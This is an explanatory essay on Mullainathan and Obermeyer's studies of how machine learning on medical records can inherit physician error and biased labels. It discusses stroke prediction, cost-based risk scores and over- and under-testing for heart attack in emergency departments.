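# Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer on machine learning and physician error

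## Testing for heart attack, and two explanations of wasted care

In two papers, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the physician Ziad Obermeyer studied what machine learning can discover from medical records, and how the decisions of the doctors who produce those records can mislead it. In *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (2017), they warned that algorithms can pick up and amplify errors in health data, using a model of stroke as their example. In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2019), a working paper that the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in 2022, they used a model of heart attack to look for mistakes in how emergency doctors choose whom to test.

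The 2022 paper opens with a patient who comes to an emergency department with chest pain and nausea. She may be having a heart attack, or she may have acid reflux, which can feel much the same. The doctor has to decide whether to test her.

### What the doctor is looking for

The coronary arteries carry blood to the heart muscle. When a new obstruction cuts off the flow in one of them, part of that muscle dies. Doctors call this an acute coronary syndrome. Mullainathan and Obermeyer call it a blockage, to distinguish it from other heart problems. A blockage can kill immediately by disrupting the heart's rhythm, and survivors may live with fatigue or heart failure. Prompt treatment helps. A cardiologist can open the artery with a stent, a flexible metal tube, or in severe cases a surgeon can route blood around the obstruction in a bypass operation. Randomized trials support both treatments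 in emergencies. Stents do not appear to lengthen life for people with stable, long-standing coronary disease, so the case for emergency testing depends on catching new blockages.

Heart attacks are hard to diagnose. Even a life-threatening blockage may cause only a mild squeezing in the chest, shortness of breath or weakness, and a virus or a strained muscle can cause the same symptoms. A doctor with any suspicion of a heart attack starts with two simple tests. The electrocardiogram (ECG) records the electrical activity of the heart. A blood test looks for troponin, a component of heart muscle that enters the bloodstream when muscle cells die. These tests help the doctor estimate the risk, but they cannot establish that an artery is blocked.

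To find out whether a coronary artery is blocked, the patient needs cardiac catheterization. A cardiologist passes an instrument into the coronary arteries, injects dye and looks on an x-ray for where the flow stops. If there is a blockage, the cardiologist places a stent during the same procedure. The doctor can order a stress test first, in which the patient walks on a treadmill or takes a drug that makes the heart work harder, while monitors detect signs that the heart isn't getting enough blood. A patient whose stress test is negative avoids catheterization, but one whose test is positive still needs it and has lost time. In the 2022 paper, "test" means either procedure, done within ten days of the emergency visit.

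Before such tests became common, emergency departments missed between 2 and 11 percent of blockages. Obermeyer (2023), in *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, still lists the missed heart attack as the top malpractice claim. But needless tests also do harm. A stress test costs thousands of dollars and a catheterization tens of thousands, on top of a night under observation. Catheterization also exposes patients to a large dose of radiation and to dye that can cause kidney failure, and it carries some risk of stroke or a damaged artery. Most patients who are tested turn out to have nothing to treat, and Obermeyer puts the share of wasted tests at up to 90 percent.

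### When a test is worth its cost

A test can lead to treatment if it is positive, but otherwise it brings only expense and risk. This assumes that patients gain nothing from knowing their heart is sound, which Obermeyer states openly in *Where machine learning fits into health and economics*, though a frightened patient might disagree. Doctors don't know the result in advance, so they have to act on the chance that it will be positive. In that sense the decision to test is a prediction problem, and better predictions would lead to better decisions.

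Mullainathan and Obermeyer put the rule in a formula. Let *b* be the probability that the patient has a blockage, *c* the cost of the test, *s* the cost of stenting and *τ* the value of the health she gains if she has a blockage and gets a stent. The test is fallible: it comes out positive for a share *q* of patients with a blockage and for a smaller share *p* of patients without one. The doctor should test if

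*b* > (*c* + *p* *s*) / (*q* *τ* − *s* (*q* − *p*)).

The top of the fraction is the expected cost of testing someone who has no blockage, which includes the test itself and the chance of a pointless stent. The bottom is how much higher the expected gain from testing is for someone who has a blockage than for someone who doesn't. If the test were perfect (*q* = 1 and *p* = 0), the risk threshold would be the cost of the test divided by the net gain from treatment. Suppose, for illustration, that a test costs $5,000 and that treating a blockage is worth $100,000 after its own costs. The doctor should then test every patient whose risk is above 5 percent and nobody whose risk is below that.

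The bar for testing differs between patients. A frail patient gains less from an invasive procedure, so *τ* is smaller and the bar is higher. A doctor who knowingly leaves a frail, high-risk patient untested may therefore be right.

### A bar set too low, or a risk misjudged

*Are We Over-Testing?* (Obermeyer and Mullainathan, 2018), an early draft of the heart attack study, cites widely used estimates that a third of the $3.3 trillion then spent each year on American health care goes on care that does little good for its cost. Economists have mostly blamed incentives. The classic works, by Kenneth Arrow (1963) and Mark Pauly (1968), are about insurance. Insured patients pay only part of the price of their care, so they use some care that they value at less than its full cost. The economists Ericson, Jaspersen and Sydnor trace this reading of the term "moral hazard" to Pauly. Similar reasoning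 applies to doctors who earn more by doing more, and that is the moral hazard at issue in the two papers. An extra test may also benefit doctors by protecting them from risk.

This explanation assumes that doctors judge risk correctly and test the riskiest patients first, but then go on to test patients whose risk is too low to justify the cost. In the formula, a doctor who gains an amount *ν* from each test acts as if the test cost *c* − *ν*, which lowers the risk threshold for testing. In the example above, a private gain of $3,000 lowers the threshold from 5 percent to 2 percent.

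Physician error is a different problem. The threshold for testing may be right, but the doctor compares it with an estimate of the patient's risk, *h*, that differs from the true risk, *b*. Three imaginary patients illustrate the consequences.

| True risk | Best choice | Doctor who judges risk correctly but gains $3,000 per test (bar at 2%) | Doctor who gains nothing but misjudges risk (bar at 5%) |
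|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No test | No test | Estimates 8%, tests |
| 3% | No test | Tests | Estimates 3%, no test |
| 10% | Test | Tests | Estimates 4%, no test |

An incentive to test lowers the level of risk at which doctors order a test. This can only add tests, because patients whose risk is high enough to need one still get it. Mullainathan and Obermeyer prove that if doctors estimate risk accurately and gain from testing, over-testing is the only inefficiency that can arise. Misjudging risk, however, can lead the same doctor to over-test some patients and under-test others.

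The usual evidence for moral hazard, the low yield of tests, fits both explanations. Yield is the share of tests that lead to a stent or bypass surgery. Obermeyer and Mullainathan point out that doctors whose risk estimates were close to random would also have a low yield, since few emergency patients have a blockage. Untested high-risk patients are better evidence for distinguishing the two explanations, because doctors who gain personally from testing have no reason to pass them over.

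The proof assumes that the gain is positive and the same for every patient. A hospital that made money on tests for well-insured patients and lost money on tests for everyone else could over-test the first group and under-test the second, even if it judged every risk perfectly. In *Overuse and Underuse of Health Care*, Baicker and Obermeyer partly answer this objection by arguing that incentives cannot explain why doctors widely neglect care that is valuable to the patient and also pays well.

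The idea that doctors misjudge is plausible. Currie, MacLeod and Musen (2025), in *Doctor Decision Making and Patient Outcomes*, a review of the field, cite estimates from the National Academy of Sciences that diagnostic errors affect 5 percent of American outpatients a year and lead to 10 percent of patient deaths. Their model separates a doctor's threshold for acting from her diagnostic skill, meaning how precisely she reads the signs of disease. A doctor with a lower threshold treats more of the sick but also more of the healthy, whereas a more skilled doctor makes better decisions for both groups.

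Mullainathan and Obermeyer use "error" to mean something slightly different from low skill. The economists Chan, Gentzkow and Yu model radiologists who know that their readings are noisy and compensate, for instance by testing more so that they miss less. The doctors in the 2022 paper instead take their estimates of risk to be correct.

### Earlier work on mistaken care

Mullainathan had already helped to make a parallel argument about patients. In *Behavioral Hazard in Health Insurance*, Baicker, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2015) used the term "behavioral hazard" for the misuse of care that results from people's mistakes. The 2012 working paper that preceded the article begins with diabetes. Drugs that lower blood glucose lengthen life and reduce the risk of blindness, yet patients take them only about 65 percent of the time. Moral hazard predicts too much care, so it does not easily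 explain why people neglect cheap care that would benefit them.

Baicker and colleagues grant that side effects researchers cannot measure sometimes explain why patients don't take their drugs. But text-message reminders raise adherence substantially, which is odd if patients had already weighed the drugs' benefits against their drawbacks. The distinction also changes how policies are judged. One field experiment eliminated heart attack survivors' copayments for their drugs. The standard formula counts the extra use as waste, so by that formula the change caused a modest loss of welfare. When Baicker and colleagues allowed for patients' mistakes, they found a welfare gain ten times as large as that loss.

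The closest earlier study of doctors, *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2016), examined CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blockage of a lung artery, usually by a clot. The symptoms are as vague as those of heart attack. Many critics think doctors order too many of these scans, yet autopsy reports suggest that about half of all cases go undiagnosed. Emergency doctors receive no direct payment for ordering a scan, which removes the most obvious incentive to order too many, though they may still worry about malpractice or the hospital's finances.

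Abaluck and colleagues studied 1.9 million emergency visits by Medicare patients between 2000 and 2009. They compared how strongly each risk factor predicted a doctor's decision to scan with how strongly it predicted a positive scan. A gap between the two means doctors give the factor the wrong weight. Doctors gave too little weight to several known risk factors in patients' histories. They also tested black patients less often than others, although black patients' risk was higher.

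The study found support for both explanations of waste. About 84 percent of doctors over-tested, meaning that scans were not worthwhile for the patients they were nearly undecided about. If no doctor over-tested, the number of scans would halve and their net benefit would rise by 60 percent. If doctors gave risk factors their proper weight, the net benefit would rise by more than 300 percent, mainly because they would find embolisms that they now miss.

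These estimates depend on a strong assumption. Abaluck and colleagues had scan results only for patients whom doctors chose to scan, and relied on their model for everyone else. Mullainathan and Obermeyer object that this assumes the researcher's data are enough to recover the risk that the doctor faced, when a doctor at the bedside has much more information. Any algorithm that learns from medical records has the same problem.

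### Labels, features and the gaps in medical data

Such an algorithm learns from past cases. Each case has a label, *y*, which is the outcome the algorithm has to predict, and a set of features, *x*, which is the information it predicts from. In the 2022 paper, the label is whether a test led to a stent or bypass surgery. The 16,405 features include the patient's age, past diagnoses, laboratory results and the main complaint staff recorded when the patient arrived.

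In training, the algorithm adjusts its calculations until its predictions fit the labels. With thousands of features, it can also fit chance patterns that will not recur, so researchers test it on hold-out data, which they exclude from training. Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained their algorithm on a random 75 percent of patients and report most results for the other 25 percent, although their paper's introduction gives the split as two thirds and one third. They kept all of a patient's visits in the same group so that the algorithm could not score well by recognizing patients from the training data.

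The algorithm's success on hold-out data shows that it predicts the label well for patients like those it trained on. But test results exist only for patients whom a doctor decided to test, and untested patients may be different. Computer scientists call this problem selective labels. It arises wherever a person's decision determines which outcomes are observed. For example, when a judge refuses bail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have offended again if released.

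Missing test results can bias an algorithm's predictions because doctors choose whom to test by what they see and hear, and much of that never enters the data. Baicker and Obermeyer give the example of a patient with chest pain and a bruise on the chest. The doctor sees that the bruise explains the pain and orders no test. An algorithm that has only "chest pain" and a medical history will rate this patient like the tested patients with the same complaint, most of whom had no such harmless explanation, so its estimate of the risk will be too high. A list of neglected high-risk patients could therefore consist largely of people whom doctors were right not to test. For this reason, Mullainathan and Obermeyer look at what happened to untested patients in the weeks after the visit instead of filling in the missing results with predictions.

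Even when every patient has a label, it can be mismeasured, meaning that the recorded outcome differs systematically from the outcome one cares about. Obermeyer asks which variable in the data is supposed to stand for "heart attack". A positive troponin test shows that heart muscle has died, whatever the cause, so using it as the label includes patients who have no blockage to open. A diagnosis code appears only if the patient sought care and a doctor recognized the problem and recorded it, and doctors have a financial reason to record some diagnoses. To avoid these problems, large clinical trials have a committee of clinicians review each case, but this is laborious and still a matter of opinion.

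The label in the 2022 paper is also flawed, because a cardiologist who inserts stents too readily makes the preceding tests look more useful than they were. Mullainathan and Obermeyer accept this bias because it makes over-testing harder to find. In other cases, bias in the label is a bigger problem, and more data will not remove it. Random errors tend to average out, but an algorithm trained on a systematically wrong label learns the error along with the disease. This was the theme of their 2017 paper, where they argued that health data are unusual because both the label *y* and the inputs *x* are faulty.

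## The 2017 paper: a stroke model that learns who gets care

Mullainathan and Obermeyer illustrated the problem with data from 177,825 emergency visits at one academic hospital. They used logistic regression to predict which patients would later have a stroke, based on their demographics and the diagnoses already in their records.

Logistic regression gives each feature a coefficient, *β*, and adds up the contributions:

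log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* + *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + …

Here *p* is the probability of a stroke and *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds. For a diagnosis, *x* is 1 if it appears in the patient's record and 0 if it doesn't. A coefficient of 0.5 would mean that the diagnosis raises the odds of a stroke by about 65 percent when the other features stay the same.

A previous stroke and a history of cardiovascular disease were among the strongest predictors, as any doctor would expect. So were accidental injury, an abnormal breast finding, colon cancer screening and sinusitis. Colon cancer screening presumably doesn't cause strokes, and people who get screened probably look after their health better than most, so their risk should if anything be lower. But all of these predictors, like a stroke itself, get onto a patient's record only if the patient sees a doctor.

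### From a stroke to a record

The stroke label is a code in a hospital database, and several people have to act before a patient's stroke leads to that code.

For a stroke to be diagnosed, the patient or someone nearby has to notice the symptoms and seek care. A drooping face or weakness on one side of the body is hard to ignore, but a stroke may cause only a headache, confusion or dizziness. Many people with such symptoms never go to a doctor. People with higher incomes or existing heart disease are more likely to go. Even the coefficient on cardiovascular history may therefore partly reflect who seeks care.

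At the hospital, a doctor has to suspect a stroke and order a brain scan. According to Philip and Ozkaya (2024), in *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments*, the recommended scan is a CT without contrast dye, because it is widely available and takes about 20 minutes. But CT is poor at detecting strokes caused by a blocked vessel, which make up 80 to 90 percent of all strokes, so the doctor may need to order another scan. Finally, someone has to enter the diagnosis as a code. If any of these steps fails, the patient goes into the data as someone who did not have a stroke.

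The features depend on similar steps. A diagnosis of sinusitis means that the patient had a blocked nose or a sore face, decided to seek care, and saw a doctor who recorded the diagnosis. Someone with the same symptoms who stayed home has no such diagnosis, so an empty record can belong to a healthy person or to a sick one who rarely sees a doctor.

### Equal risk, unequal records

If we ignore the few patients whom doctors wrongly diagnose with a stroke, then:

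recorded risk = true risk × chance that a stroke gets recorded.

An algorithm that learns from records estimates the left side of this equation. A feature can raise that estimate by raising the true risk, the chance of a record, or both. For example, two groups of patients might have the same risk of stroke but use care differently.

| | Frequent users of care | Rare users of care |
|---|---|---|
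| Patients | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Strokes | 200 | 200 |
| Patients with a stroke who seek care | 180 (90%) | 120 (60%) |
| Of these, patients whose doctor finds and records the stroke | 162 (90%) | 84 (70%) |
| True risk | 2% | 2% |
| Recorded risk | 1.62% | 0.84% |

A logistic regression on these records would give frequent use of care a coefficient of about 0.66, even though using care often has no effect on stroke. If the data didn't directly record how often patients see doctors, sinusitis, screening and minor injuries could stand in for it. Testing the model on hold-out data would not expose the mistake, because strokes are missing from that data too.

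Random errors in a feature usually weaken its apparent relationship with the outcome. Errors in medical records can instead create an apparent relationship, because people who tend to see doctors are more likely to have both the features and the label recorded.

Gaps in the features also make a blank entry mean different things for the two groups. Suppose 30 percent of each group has high blood pressure, and doctors have recorded it for 90 percent of the affected frequent users but only half of the affected rare users. Among patients with no recorded diagnosis, 4 percent of the frequent users and 18 percent of the rare users then have high blood pressure. An algorithm that treats all these patients as free of the condition will be wrong more often about the rare users.

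Now suppose the hospital offers preventive care to everyone with a predicted risk above 1 percent. All the frequent users and none of the rare users qualify, even though both groups have the same number of strokes. If some of the frequent users had so many visits because their doctors earned money from each one, the algorithm treats the results of moral hazard as signs of illness and recommends more care for the same people.

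The algorithm also copies the doctors' errors. In the example, 36 rare users went to hospital with a stroke that the doctor missed. They appear in the data as patients with suspicious symptoms and no stroke, so the algorithm learns that patients like them are safe. Machine learning could therefore automate both moral hazard and error, the two problems named in the 2017 paper's title.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer warn that algorithms can even magnify such errors. For example, doctors who trusted a low score might find only 50 percent of the strokes among rare users who seek care, instead of 70 percent. The next version of the algorithm would then learn from 60 recorded strokes instead of 84, and would estimate the risk at 0.6 percent.

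### How much the regression establishes

The argument is more convincing than the regression that illustrates it. The stroke coefficients for colon cancer screening and sinusitis, the two oddest items on the list, are not statistically significant and could be chance patterns in one hospital's data.

Accidental injury and abnormal breast findings might predict stroke for medical reasons. A neck injury can tear an artery and cause a stroke, and a fall may be a sign of frailty or of an earlier, undetected stroke. Some drugs for breast cancer raise the risk of clots. Such links seem unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but the regression can't rule them out. Its data include only recorded strokes, so it can't separate a feature's effect on stroke from its effect on whether a stroke gets recorded.

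Mullainathan and Obermeyer also report coefficients for death within 30 days, a useful comparison because detecting a death doesn't depend on anyone suspecting it or ordering a test. But most patients who die soon after an emergency visit die of something other than a stroke, so a feature could predict one outcome and not the other for purely medical reasons. To settle the question, researchers would need data on the strokes doctors missed.

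Whether the label is mismeasured also depends on how the hospital uses the prediction. A manager planning how many beds the stroke ward will need should predict recorded strokes, since patients whose strokes go unrecognized do not occupy those beds. The label becomes a problem when the hospital uses the same prediction to decide who is in danger.

### Missed strokes in Florida

Philip and Ozkaya found a way to identify many missed strokes. Patients whose stroke goes undiagnosed tend to get worse and soon return to hospital, so their later visits show what was wrong at the first one. The study covers 1,368,560 emergency visits in Florida in 2016 by patients aged 18 to 80 with any symptom associated with stroke. Philip and Ozkaya followed these patients through later emergency, inpatient and outpatient records.

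Doctors missed 28 percent of strokes in Black patients and 16 percent in other patients. The gap remained about as large when Philip and Ozkaya controlled for age, sex, other illnesses and insurance. Black patients with a stroke were 11.5 percentage points less likely to get the brain scans that the stroke protocol requires, and this difference accounted for over 90 percent of the gap in missed diagnoses. Among patients who got adequate scans, doctors missed strokes about equally often in both groups.

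By these figures, if an algorithm's label were the diagnosis at the first visit, its data would contain 72 of every 100 strokes among Black patients and 84 of every 100 among others. If both groups had the same true risk, the recorded risk would be 14 percent lower for Black patients. This distortion is smaller than in the invented example, but the estimate leaves out differences in who seeks care, because everyone in the Florida data had already come to an emergency department.

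Philip and Ozkaya avoided this bias by training their own algorithm on the strokes they had inferred from later visits. Among patients in the same tenth of predicted risk, they found that doctors tested Black patients 24 percent less often. They estimate that unequal treatment by doctors explains about 65 percent of the overall difference in testing.

In their model, this unequal treatment arises because doctors set a higher bar for testing Black patients and judge their risk less precisely. The spread of doctors' estimates around the algorithm's prediction was on average 19 percent wider for Black patients. Using the same bar for everyone would close half of the gap in missed strokes. A risk score might make doctors' judgments more precise, but would not by itself lead them to lower a bar they had set too high.

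The method still misses some strokes. A patient who recovered at home, died without returning or went to a hospital in another state counts as someone who never had one. If Black patients were less likely to come back, the true gap would be wider than the study reports. The algorithm also lacks some information that doctors have at the bedside. Philip and Ozkaya included race as a feature to capture group differences in this unrecorded information, but that can correct for them only on average.

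The Florida study shows that doctors' missed diagnoses are common and follow a pattern, which an algorithm would need in order to learn them. The study does not test whether an algorithm trained on first diagnoses would repeat those misses.

This matters for a stroke model built on earlier data from the same state. *A Machine Learning Approach to Support Urgent Stroke Triage Using Administrative Data* presents an algorithm that uses only information available when the patient arrives at the hospital. Its developers recommend it especially for poorly equipped emergency departments in rural areas. They also note that strokes are more often diagnosed too late for treatment in patients who are female, are Black or Hispanic, live in rural areas, or are older and covered by Medicare. If doctors never diagnosed some of these patients at all, the records contain too few strokes from the groups the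 algorithm is supposed to help, and its measured accuracy would not reveal this.

More sophisticated methods may not help. In a 2023 study reported by Duke Health, algorithms for predicting stroke performed worse for Black adults than for white adults, and advanced machine learning did no better than a simple method based on patients' answers to questions. This fits the argument that the data limits the algorithms, although faulty labels are only one possible reason for the result.

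Language models can search patients' messages to their doctors for early signs of stroke, and may find symptoms that no doctor wrote down. But such a model can learn only from patients who send messages, and if its label is a diagnosis in the record, it still depends on a doctor having recognized the stroke.

### Doctors' opinions as labels

In 2017, Mullainathan and Obermeyer thought that some medical labels did not have this problem. They contrasted stroke with diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the blood vessels at the back of the eye. Algorithms learn to detect it from photographs that eye specialists have graded. They argued that if the aim is to automate the specialists' work, the majority opinion of several specialists is a straightforward label, because it is exactly what the algorithm should reproduce. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019), they and their colleagues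 still called such consensus labels "gold-standard". But they found that leaving some photographs to human experts gave the best results, even though the algorithm was more accurate overall.

By 2023, Obermeyer's emphasis had changed. In a lecture that year, he used the best-known retinopathy study as an example of a "human labels" playbook that medical machine learning had adopted wholesale, including for electrocardiograms and pathology slides. An algorithm trained this way learns to automate human judgment, so it will copy the health care system's problems and even scale them up. In a 2025 lecture, he granted that automation can cut costs and remove noise, but called it an unambitious goal.

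Both positions can be right, because a majority vote removes only some kinds of error. If three specialists each misread 20 percent of photographs and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong about only 10 percent. But if all three learned the same mistaken rule in medical school, they will make the same mistakes, and the vote won't correct them. Discussing the difficult cases until they agree may produce better labels, but it won't correct a shared mistake either. The algorithm will make that mistake too, on every photograph it grades, and will score well in any test that uses the specialists' opinion as the right answer.

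Retinopathy is a fairly favorable case because the damage is visible in the photograph and every photograph gets a grade. With stroke, the doctor's judgment also determines whether anyone checks for it.

### Cost as a stand-in for need

*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, which Mullainathan and Obermeyer wrote with Brian Powers and Christine Vogeli in 2019, reported a mismeasured label in an algorithm that was already in wide use. Many health systems offer extra help to patients with several chronic illnesses, and use algorithms to choose the patients. Mullainathan (2021) said in a lecture that such algorithms cover more than a hundred million people.

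The algorithm in the study predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and the health system treated this as a measure of how much care the patient needed. But the system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. Removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

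This is much stronger evidence than the stroke regression because the researchers could compare the label with other measures of health, such as the number of chronic illnesses in a patient's record. Those measures also depend on visits to the doctor, so they probably understate illness among people with poor access to care. If they do, the real disparity was larger.

One remedy is a label that depends less on doctors' decisions. In the 2025 lecture, Obermeyer described an algorithm that predicts sudden cardiac death from electrocardiograms. It uses 401,765 recordings from 119,724 patients, and its label comes from death certificates. A death certificate exists whether or not a doctor suspected heart disease, although someone still has to decide the cause of death. For heart attack, a catheterization result measures the disease more directly, but it exists only for patients whom a doctor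 chose to test.

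## The 2022 paper: who is tested for heart attack and who should be

The heart attack study uses the records of one large, highly ranked academic hospital from January 2010 to May 2015. Mullainathan and Obermeyer excluded patients who were unlikely to benefit from an invasive procedure, such as people aged 80 or over, nursing home residents and people with dementia or advanced cancer. They also excluded anyone with a recent heart attack, because a test might only follow up a known problem. This left 246,265 emergency visits by 129,859 patients. Doctors ordered a test after 7,320 of these visits, or about 3 percent.

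Patients with no apparent heart problem stayed in the sample because the triage nurse records only one symptom, which can be misleading. In the paper's appendix, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) list the complaints of all 1,069 patients who received a stent or bypass after a test. Most had chest pain, but four had come in about a foot or ankle and two about a nosebleed.

The algorithm combines two methods, LASSO and gradient boosting. LASSO is a form of regression that discards most features and keeps those that improve its predictions. Gradient boosting builds a series of decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained both to predict the yield of testing, but the training data included fewer than 6,000 tested visits and more than 16,000 features. They therefore trained a second pair of models to predict adverse events in the much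 larger group of untested patients, and combined all four sets of predictions. According to the appendix, they used 70 percent of patients for training and 5 percent for combining the models, and held out the other 25 percent.

### Using outcomes to judge decisions

Mullainathan and Obermeyer used the algorithm only to sort patients into groups by predicted risk. They then looked at what happened to each group, rather than assuming that a doctor who disagreed with the algorithm was wrong. Their Lemma 1 sets out when those outcomes reveal a mistake.

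A group is over-tested if doctors test some of its members and

yield < *c* / (*τ̃* − *s*).

As before, *c* is the cost of a test and *s* the cost of stenting. *τ̃* is the average value of treating a patient whose test is positive, including false positives. A test always costs *c*, but brings the net gain *τ̃* − *s* only when it leads to treatment. At the earlier illustrative costs ($5,000 per test, $100,000 gained per treatment), the threshold is 5 percent. The lemma also requires the group's yield to be below the average for all tests. The group's positive results are then no more likely than average to reflect real blockages, so using *τ̃* does not undervalue the group's tests.

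A group is under-tested if its untested members could tolerate treatment and their rate of adverse events is above

*μ* + *ζb\**.

Here *b\** is the risk above which a test is worth its cost, *μ* is the rate of adverse events in people without a blockage, and *ζ* is the amount an untreated blockage adds to that rate. Nobody knows *μ* or *ζ* for these patients, so Mullainathan and Obermeyer took a threshold from the rules emergency doctors use to decide whom to test. Under those rules, if more than 2 percent of an untested group have an adverse event within 30 days, doctors should have considered testing that group.

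The lemma applies to any group, however the researchers chose it. A poor algorithm might fail to find the groups that doctors treat badly, but its predictions don't enter the final calculation. The lemma also holds when doctors have information that the algorithm lacks.

### Tests that predictably find little

The average test at the hospital looks worthwhile, with a yield of 14.6 percent and a cost of $89,714 per year of life gained, well under the common limit of $150,000. Many tests could still be wasteful. Suppose doctors order 500 tests in each of two groups, with the same illustrative costs as above, and find 5 blockages in the first group and 95 in the second. Together the tests cost $5 million and bring $10 million in benefits. But the first group's tests cost $2.5 million and bring only $500,000 in benefits, so dropping them would save a net $2 million.

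The hospital's tests varied in the same way. The table divides tested patients in the hold-out data into fifths by predicted risk. The last column uses the same cutoffs for all patients, tested or not.

| Predicted risk | Yield | Cost per life-year | Share of all patients at this risk whom doctors tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 1.1% | $1,352,466 | 1.2% |
| Second | 3.6% | $318,603 | 1.7% |
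| Third | 7.0% | $192,482 | 4.7% |
| Fourth | 16.8% | $114,146 | 8.8% |
| Highest fifth | 42.9% | $46,017 | 38.3% |

At a limit of $150,000 per life-year, 62.4 percent of tests were not worth their cost. Mullainathan and Obermeyer note that this figure would understate the waste if some stents were unnecessary. It would overstate the waste if a test found a blockage but the patient got no stent, which they consider rare because the cardiologist can see the blockage and can usually treat it during the same procedure.

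The 62.4 percent also depends on how much treatment helps. Mullainathan and Obermeyer assume that it prevents a quarter of the harm from a blockage, and call this conservative. The figure comes from trials that compared early stenting with drugs and close observation, whereas a patient whose blockage goes undiagnosed gets neither. But a low estimate of the benefit is conservative only for under-testing, because it makes over-testing look worse. If their calculations are extended to a treatment that prevents half the harm, testing costs about $530,000 per life-year in the lowest fifth, still very poor value, but just under $150,000 in the second fifth. The worst tests are wasteful on any reasonable assumption, but the total waste is less certain.

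### High-risk patients whom doctors don't test

Doctors tested only 38.3 percent of patients in the highest range of risk, where testing is most worthwhile. This could be a serious mistake, but the algorithm's predictions can't show this because of selective labels. If the predictions were right, testing everyone else in the hold-out data would have produced 2,738 positive results in addition to the 266 doctors found. Doctors would then be missing nine in ten blockages, which is not plausible.

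Mullainathan and Obermeyer left ECGs out of their main model because only 29 percent of patients had one, so the algorithm lacks some of what an ECG shows. Among tested patients with the same predicted risk, those with ST elevation, a warning sign on the ECG, were 25 percentage points more likely to test positive. Doctors were also more likely to test patients who had it. When Mullainathan and Obermeyer added the ECG recordings to the model, predicted risk fell for 97.5 percent of patients, including all of the highest-risk untested ones.

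The ECG probably doesn't account for all of that fall. The new model also used whether a patient had been tested, and for untested patients it was trained to predict adverse events instead of positive tests. Adverse events were rare among untested patients, so the predictions for them would probably have fallen even if the ECG had been useless. The result for ST elevation is clearer evidence that doctors have valuable private information.

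Mullainathan and Obermeyer checked whether doctors were right to leave these patients untested by counting adverse events in the next 30 days: heart damage confirmed by a troponin test, a dangerous heart rhythm, or death. Only 1.1 percent of untested patients had one, so testing everybody would make no sense. But in the highest-risk fifth the rate was 8.3 percent, which is four times the clinical threshold and above the 3.4 percent that they estimate corresponds to the $150,000 limit.

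This fifth contains only 0.9 percent of untested patients, because its cutoffs come from the tested ones. In the hold-out data, it has about 540 visits and 45 adverse events, so the rate is imprecise. Some events are also missing. Ribers and Ullrich (2020) point out in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill* that the heart attack study treats a patient who never comes back to the hospital as having recovered. The data don't include patients at another large hospital two blocks away. Social Security records supply most deaths, but a heart attack treated elsewhere would go uncounted, which makes under-testing harder to find.

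A more serious problem is that high-risk patients may be sicker in general. The lemma assumes the same background rate of adverse events, *μ*, for everyone, but an older patient with diabetes is more likely to die of other causes. Deaths are therefore weak evidence of a missed blockage. Confirmed heart damage and dangerous rhythms are better evidence, and 4.9 percent of untested patients in the highest-risk quarter had one of these. That is still more than twice the threshold, although a blockage isn't the only possible cause.

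### Patients too frail to treat

A doctor might know that a patient is at high risk and still not test her because she is too frail for a stent. Mullainathan and Obermeyer had already excluded untested patients with a diagnosis of heart damage or a positive troponin test, assuming that their doctors knew of the danger and had a reason not to test. The untested high-risk patients who remained averaged 58.5 years old, about the same as tested patients. Patients with a recorded reason to avoid treatment were ten years older.

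Frailty may also go unrecorded, so Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked for signs that a doctor had suspected a blockage. A frail patient with a suspected blockage should still get an ECG, which is cheap and harmless and helps the doctor choose drugs and decide how closely to monitor her. In the highest-risk quarter, 19 percent of all patients had neither a test nor an ECG. Of these patients, 4.3 percent had an adverse event within 30 days. Among untested patients who also had no troponin test, the rate was 6.6 percent.

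These rates suggest that doctors overlooked the danger. They are lower than the 7.5 percent for all untested patients in this quarter, so some of the others probably went untested for good reasons. The evidence from patients without an ECG is also less certain than it seems. For the highest-risk fifth, the appendix gives a rate of 4.2 percent with a standard error of 1.9 percentage points, so the true rate could be below the 2 percent threshold.

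### Shifts that test more and shifts that test less

Testing high-risk patients at random would show whether testing helps them. Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked for something close to such an experiment in the differences between the hospital's shifts. Triage nurses see patients first, and what they report can influence the doctor. One nurse might tell the doctor that a patient with chest pain is sweating, while another might attribute the sweating to the weather and not mention it. Which team a patient sees depends on when she arrives, so whether she is tested depends partly on chance.

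For each patient, they calculated the shift's testing rate from the other patients, so that the patient's own test could not affect it. They then compared outcomes across 123,289 patients' first visits, controlling for predicted risk and for the year, week, day and hour of arrival. On average, patients who came during high-testing shifts did no better. But in the highest-risk fifth, mortality over the next year was about 2.5 percentage points lower on the shifts that tested most than on those that tested least, a reduction of about a third.

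This result measures deaths directly, so objections about the 2 percent threshold or whether stents were necessary do not apply to it. Mortality also would not have fallen if the extra patients tested had been too frail to benefit.

The comparison could still be misleading if healthier patients happened to come in during high-testing shifts. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found no significant differences in age, sex, race, income or risk factors for heart disease, and only a tiny difference in predicted risk. Doctors on high-testing shifts might also have given better care in other ways. Mullainathan and Obermeyer reply that better care in general should have helped low-risk patients too, but those patients did no better. In their regression, high-testing shifts are associated with slightly higher mortality among patients with a predicted risk near zero. Needless tests can do harm, but doctors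 test very few of these patients, so the higher mortality may mean that the shifts differed in some other way.

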